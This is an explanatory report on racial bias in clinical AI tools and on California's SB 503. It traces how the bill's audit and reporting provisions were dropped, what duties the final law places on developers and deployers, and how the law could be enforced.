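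Another example is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate blood oxygen, and which can read too high on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a recent review, cites evidence that patients have died at higher rates when the devices missed low oxygen. A program trained on the readings would use the wrong values as if they were correct. Weber Pierson mentioned the devices to Bowers when she introduced SB 503, but not in the later article.

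More surprisingly, she did not use an example from obstetrics, which would have connected the bill to her own specialty. In 2007 researchers released a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean. It gave Black and Latina women lower odds than similar White women, which could steer them toward another cesarean. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) discusses the calculator at some length. Weber Pierson's article instead uses examples from kidney care, lung care and hospital management, and describes no patient of her own.

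### Recent studies of clinical AI

Newer studies have found bias in some medical AI systems and little or none in others. Many of these studies measure accuracy with a statistic called AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has or develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients. The researchers think the gap may come from the training data, which included more White patients. The committee gave the same explanation for bias in health-care AI generally. White patients have historically had more access to care, so they appear more often in medical records.

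But unrepresentative data do not always produce a biased model. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* describes a model that detects weak heart function. Its developers trained it only on White patients, but it worked consistently across racial groups. The signs of a weak heart may look much the same in everyone.

*Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression*, a study close to Weber Pierson's field, found almost no gap in scores between Black patients (0.722) and White patients (0.726). The score for Hispanic patients was slightly lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers found a similar, statistically significant gap in a larger dataset.

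Whether a model seems fair can also depend on the test used. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* discusses four models that predicted which of 112,077 patients would return to the hospital after surgery for colorectal cancer. The models' error rates differed between racial groups, yet all four passed a common fairness test that compares how often Black and White patients receive a favorable prediction.

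Most developers may not be checking for bias. By one count in the review of digital health equity, only 5 of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery included any analysis of equity. The lack of testing is a stronger argument for SB 503 than the claim that biased data will produce biased software. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's design or training data whether it will treat groups differently, so someone has to test it.

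### When to remove race

Rhonda Smith directs the California Black Health Network, which sponsored SB 503. She told Bowers, "There should never be any race-based adjustment in delivering patient care." Weber Pierson's article does not go that far. She asks developers and health-care providers to identify, reduce and monitor bias, which is the better approach because the right fix for bias depends on its cause.

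| Cause of bias | Example | Remedy | Does removing race help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race term in a formula | 2009 kidney equation | Refit the formula and add a better marker | Yes, but deleting the term alone can add errors |
| Poor choice of target | Risk score based on cost | Predict illness instead of cost | No, the score did not use race |
| Unrepresentative data | Pancreatic cancer model | Add patients from the missing groups and test each group | Not by itself |

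Weber Pierson's office says that the researchers on the Optum study cut the bias by more than 80 percent by changing what the score predicted. That kind of repair is fairly cheap, but collecting data from thousands more patients is expensive, especially for a rare disease. To find bias of either kind, the developer needs to know patients' race, even if the model never uses it to make a prediction.

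Two recent studies had opposite results on whether a model should use race. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that adding race made a model miss more Black and Hispanic emergency patients who needed a hospital bed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, a single model for everyone consistently underestimated the risk for Black patients. Separate models for Black and White patients corrected this without losing accuracy.

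The results may differ because the models predicted different things. The emergency model learned from doctors' past decisions to admit patients, so using race could help it copy unequal treatment. The kidney model predicted how a disease would develop, which depends less on a doctor's judgment. If this explanation is right, a complete ban on using race in medical software would prevent some harm but also make some tools worse for Black patients.

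### Innovation and other AI laws

An opinion writer argued in the Times of San Diego (September 2025) that health technology bills such as SB 503 slow innovation, raise costs and limit access to care, especially in the communities they are supposed to help. The writer supported the bill's goals but wanted a more workable framework. Weber Pierson replied in an article that SB 503 "was not written to slow innovation" and that she encourages new medical technology.

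Her reply explains her intentions but doesn't answer the objection, which is about the law's effects. A tool that works equally well for everyone still helps nobody while it waits for a review, and testing will be harder for a small company to afford than for Optum. But the Optum score shows that a biased tool can stay in wide use until outside researchers get access to its data. The strength of the objection depends on how much testing the law requires.

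In 2025, Weber Pierson also co-authored two laws on chatbots. AB 489, by Mia Bonta, stops AI chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed doctors or other clinicians. Weber Pierson's office says the law holds the companies that operate them to the same rules on deceptive titles as people. SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. It requires reports on risks to users' safety and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human.

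Neither law is about racial bias. AB 489 is the closer of the two to her medical background, because patients may follow bad advice if they think it comes from a doctor. But SB 503, which she wrote, is much better evidence of her views on AI.

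## SB 503: how the health-care AI bill changed and what the law requires

SB 503 requires the developers of clinical AI, and the health facilities and doctors' offices that use it, to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias. Much of the debate in 2025 was about how the state would check their work. Successive versions of the bill proposed an advisory board, regular tests, independent audits and public reports, but the final law includes none of these.

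### Origins and sponsors

Weber Pierson told legislators that the 2023 report of California's reparations task force inspired the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Health. Her mother wrote the 2020 law that created the task force to study the lasting effects of slavery and propose remedies. One of the report's examples is a biased hospital algorithm, apparently the Optum risk score. The report's influence on the bill is better documented than any influence from Weber Pierson's medical practice. In her statements in the committee analyses, she cites research on bias but does not mention her own patients.

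In April 2025 the bill had no outside sponsor. By July the California Black Health Network was sponsoring it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Kaiser Permanente, the state's hospital and medical associations and the group Oakland Privacy as supporters. Eleven other Democrats co-authored it, including Mia Bonta, whose Health Committee reviewed it. The Legislative Black Caucus made it a priority.

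### How the bill changed

| Version | Tools covered | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI models in health care | State advisory board, bias tests every three years |
| April 10, 2025 | Decision tools of any kind, AI or not | Bias tests by developers every three years |
| July 17, 2025 | AI for clinical decisions or allocating resources | Yearly independent audits from 2030, with public summaries |
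| September 4, 2025 | AI for clinical decisions or allocating resources | Reports to the state health department from 2027, published online |
| Final law, 2026 | AI for clinical decisions on timing of care, diagnosis or treatment | None by the state or an auditor |

An earlier version of SB 503 would have had two state departments appoint an advisory board to develop good practices for AI in health care, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB503*, a summary on a bill-tracking site. The bill no longer included the board by April 10, when Weber Pierson rewrote it to follow a federal rule.

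That rule comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patients, including AI, formulas and flowcharts. Hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then try to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Senate Judiciary Committee found that the April text "largely codifies" the rule but adds duties for developers, whom the federal rule generally does not cover.

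The duty to identify tools by their inputs has a serious gap. A hospital could have overlooked the Optum score because it did not use race, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied. Amendments on June 30 closed the gap by covering any AI system with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impact, but they also limited the bill to AI, which excluded ordinary formulas.

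The Senate had passed the April version 38-0 on May 29. In July the Assembly Health Committee approved the amended bill 16-0, and the privacy committee approved it 13-0 after Weber Pierson agreed to add audits. Starting January 1, 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether developers were meeting their duties. The privacy committee was adding audits to several AI bills that year and chose 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop.

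The bill lost some support because of its audit requirement. The California Hospital Association had written on July 3 that the June amendments resolved its concerns. On August 7 it opposed the audit requirement, arguing that developers would pass the cost on to hospitals and that no accepted standards existed for auditors or the AI they would examine. It knew of only one company in California that claimed to do such audits, and said the bill did not make clear whether auditors should examine a developer's efforts or the AI system itself.

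ATA Action (2025), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, raised the same question that day. It added that developers might have to give unfinished products to auditors whose qualifications the bill did not define. These were good objections to the drafting. The 2030 start date left time to resolve them, but ATA Action said companies were already deciding which products to build.

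The state health department told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that enforcing the bill's basic duties would also require about $9.3 million a year and 47 staff. The staff would write regulations defining "reasonable efforts" and inspect health facilities. The department would have faced this cost even if the audits were removed.

The September 4 version replaced audits with reports. According to AGORA's *California SB 503* (2025), a copy of that text, developers would have had to report to the department before releasing a system or a substantial update, and deployers would have had to report every year. The department would have published the reports but would not have had to test any AI. TechNet, a technology industry group, still opposed the bill because it considered the definition of a developer too broad.

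Six days later, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had the bill moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB503* (2025). This postponed the final Assembly vote and made SB 503 a two-year bill. The reason is unclear, since no one had voted against it in committee or on the Senate floor.

The Assembly passed a rewritten version 70-1 on August 24, 2026, and the Senate agreed to the changes 39-0 the next day. Digital Democracy lists no committee hearing on the bill that year and only about two minutes of discussion in each house. Newsom signed it on September 30 as Chapter 857 of the 2026 statutes. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

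### What the law requires

The duties below come from the chaptered text. The law does not require annual reports to the state, though some online summaries of SB 503 still mention them.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impact | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Reduce that risk | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable and proportionate steps |
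| Provide documentation | Yes, to deployers | No |
| Monitor the system regularly | No | Yes |

For each system identified as risky, the developer must give deployers a statement of its intended uses and known or foreseeable risks. The developer must also explain:

- what kinds of data trained the system, and how well they represent different groups if that information is available
- how the developer checked the quality of the data
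- how the developer evaluated the system's performance, limits and bias
- what the system should produce, and its intended benefits
- what risks of bias remain, and what the developer has done about them
- how deployers should use and monitor the system.

Developers must add anything else that deployers reasonably need to understand the results and watch for bias. They must provide the documents on request, make them available by the time of the first sale, and provide them again with each material update.

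This part of the law follows advice from the Assembly Health Committee, which urged Weber Pierson in July 2025 to require disclosures. The committee cited a 2022 survey by the state attorney general in which many hospitals said they relied on assurances from vendors that the vendors' tools were unbiased. Reed Smith expects deployers to welcome the documents because developers are generally unwilling to provide them.

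Developers may follow a widely accepted industry standard or provide the results of regular impact assessments. One possible example is the "applied model card" from the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and AI experts. The card lists an AI system's uses, limits and known biases, much like a nutrition label. A hospital that builds a system for its own use does not have to write the detailed documentation if it already has the same information.

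### What the law leaves out

The law excludes systems for booking appointments, sending reminders, educating patients and processing payments, as long as the work does not require a professional license. This exclusion probably covers software that predicts missed appointments, which the Health Committee had used as an example of a biased tool. The University of California, San Francisco found that such software led to more double-booking of poor and marginalized patients.

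Weber Pierson's main examples of bias may also fall outside the law. The kidney and lung equations are ordinary formulas and probably do not count as AI. Earlier versions clearly covered tools like the Optum score because they included AI for "health care resource allocation", but the final law omits that phrase. A court could still decide that the score affected treatment. As late as September 2026, San Bernardino American News' *California's AI Oversight* (2026) quoted Weber Pierson describing the bill as covering resource allocation.

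It is also unclear whether the duty to identify risky systems covers general-purpose chatbots, because it applies only to systems "developed for use by deployers". A chatbot sold to hospitals for diagnosis would count, but one made for the general public probably would not, even if a doctor asked it about a patient. This narrower wording partly addresses TechNet's complaint that the bill could cover companies that never intended their products for medicine.

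Health insurers are not deployers under SB 503. A 2024 state law already bars them from using AI that discriminates.

The Assembly's analysts described the state's list of protected characteristics as broader than the federal one. It adds religion, sexual orientation, primary language and immigration status, among others, but omits age, so a tool that works badly for older patients could violate the federal rule without triggering any duty under SB 503. The list also omits income, although a student group had asked for it to be included because some asthma models are less accurate for poorer patients.

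### An example from childbirth

In a hypothetical case, a clinic buys an AI tool that predicts which patients will hemorrhage, or bleed dangerously, during or after childbirth. Staff make extra preparations for anyone with a predicted risk of 5 percent or more. Two years later, the clinic reviews its records and finds that the tool missed 12 of 60 hemorrhages among White patients (20 percent) and 8 of 20 among Black patients (40 percent).

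The vendor's duties began before the sale. Black women in the United States die from pregnancy and childbirth at much higher rates than White women, and medical data often underrepresent Black patients, so the vendor could reasonably have foreseen a racial gap in the tool's results. It should have tested the tool separately for each group and tried to fix any difference. It also owed the clinic the documents described above, including advice on monitoring.

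The clinic had its own duty to look for risks, and its review of the records is the kind of monitoring the law requires. With only 80 hemorrhages, the gap could be due to chance. The law sets no threshold for how large or certain a gap must be before a deployer acts. But it covers foreseeable risks as well as proven ones, and a missed hemorrhage can be fatal, so waiting for statistical proof would be hard to defend.

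A proportionate first step would be to lower the cutoff for every patient, perhaps to 3 percent. This would catch more hemorrhages but cause more false alarms. The Health Committee described a similar fix at UC Davis, where researchers found that a model underestimated Black and Hispanic patients' chances of needing emergency or hospital care. They chose a new cutoff to reduce the problem. They said a part-time statistical analyst could do this kind of check, but some small clinics do not have one.

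The clinic should also tell the vendor, although the law does not require it to. The vendor would then know about the possible bias and have to make reasonable efforts to reduce it. It could combine data from all its customers to check whether the gap is real. If it released a material update, it would have to provide new documentation. Until then, other clinics might learn of the problem only if they asked.

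Neither the vendor nor the clinic would have to tell patients, report to the state or stop using the tool. But if a Black patient sued for discrimination, neither could use compliance with SB 503 as a defense.

AB 1979, which Newsom also signed in 2026, would also apply. It uses the same definition of a clinical decision support system and requires the clinic to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment. A doctor must be free to prepare for a hemorrhage even if the tool predicts a low risk.

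Newsom vetoed two related bills, AB 2575 and SB 903. AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding AI. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* says it would have barred hospitals from punishing a worker even when a patient was harmed. Newsom objected that the state's labor commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Because of this veto, the doctor in the example has a right to independent judgment but no new protection from an employer who dislikes how the doctor uses it. Newsom considered SB 903, which covered AI in mental health care, too broad, partly because it would have required a professional to approve routine screening results.

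### The request for a veto

The amendments met ATA Action's main demand from 2025 by removing the audits, but the group still asked Newsom to veto the bill. In its letter, ATA Action (2026) thanked Weber Pierson's staff for improving the text but raised three remaining objections.

The first was that the law does not protect trade secrets in the documentation. This is true, but several of the required items are only "high-level summaries", and the developer gives them to customers, not the public. The law also does not prevent a developer from asking customers to keep them confidential. The risk of disclosure is probably greater with public hospitals, which have to answer public-records requests, although California law offers trade secrets some protection from those requests.

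ATA Action also argued that "biased impact" is unworkable because the law defines it as harm to an individual. Discrimination law usually compares groups, and one patient's bad outcome can have many causes. The definition is awkward, but developers must reduce the *risk* of biased impacts, and they can measure that risk by comparing error rates between groups. The objection is stronger in a dispute over a single patient.

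Finally, ATA Action wanted the state to accept documents prepared for federal regulators for products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared. SB 503 does not guarantee this, but a developer can reuse any federal paperwork that contains the required information. A company that has tested its product on different groups should have little extra work to do.

### Enforcement without audits

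SB 503 assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The 2025 versions would have been part of the Health and Safety Code, and the Assembly Health Committee expected the state health department's licensing staff to enforce them in hospitals and clinics, but no agency specifically oversaw doctors' offices or AI developers. The final law is in the Business and Professions Code and gives the department no role. This change probably helped remove the $9.3 million annual cost.

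An early version of AB 2575 included enforcement provisions that SB 503 lacked. According to a California Legislature analysis, it made the state's facility licensing system and medical boards responsible for handling violations of its disclosure rules. It also declared violations of the bill to be unfair competition.

California's unfair competition law may still apply to violations of SB 503. That law allows the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys to sue businesses for unlawful practices, even if the law they broke has no penalty of its own. Courts can order a business to change its conduct and, in cases brought by public prosecutors, impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property, which would exclude many patients whose only loss was worse care. An injured patient could also cite a breach of SB 503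 in a negligence case, but would have to prove that the breach contributed to the injury.

"Reasonable efforts" can have legal force without an audit. Courts routinely judge whether people acted reasonably in negligence cases, and a developer with no record of testing for bias would be in a weak position. Hospitals can also compare the documentation before they buy. A large customer such as Kaiser can refuse to buy from a vendor whose answers are poor, and this pressure may influence vendors more than the threat of a lawsuit.

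The bigger weakness is that outsiders will see very little. Developers have to document only the systems they identify as risky, so a developer that wrongly decides its product is safe may provide nothing. Any documents go to deployers, and neither patients nor outside researchers like those who exposed the Optum score have a right to see them. The September 2025 version would at least have put reports online, although companies would have written them themselves.

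The July 2025 text would have had outside auditors judge compliance with the same undefined phrase, "reasonable efforts". The hospital association was right that auditors had no accepted standards to work from. That objection became weaker in September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state framework for independent AI audits. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only Connecticut and Virginia had done this before. SB 503 does not require anyone to use the framework, but a later bill could add that requirement.
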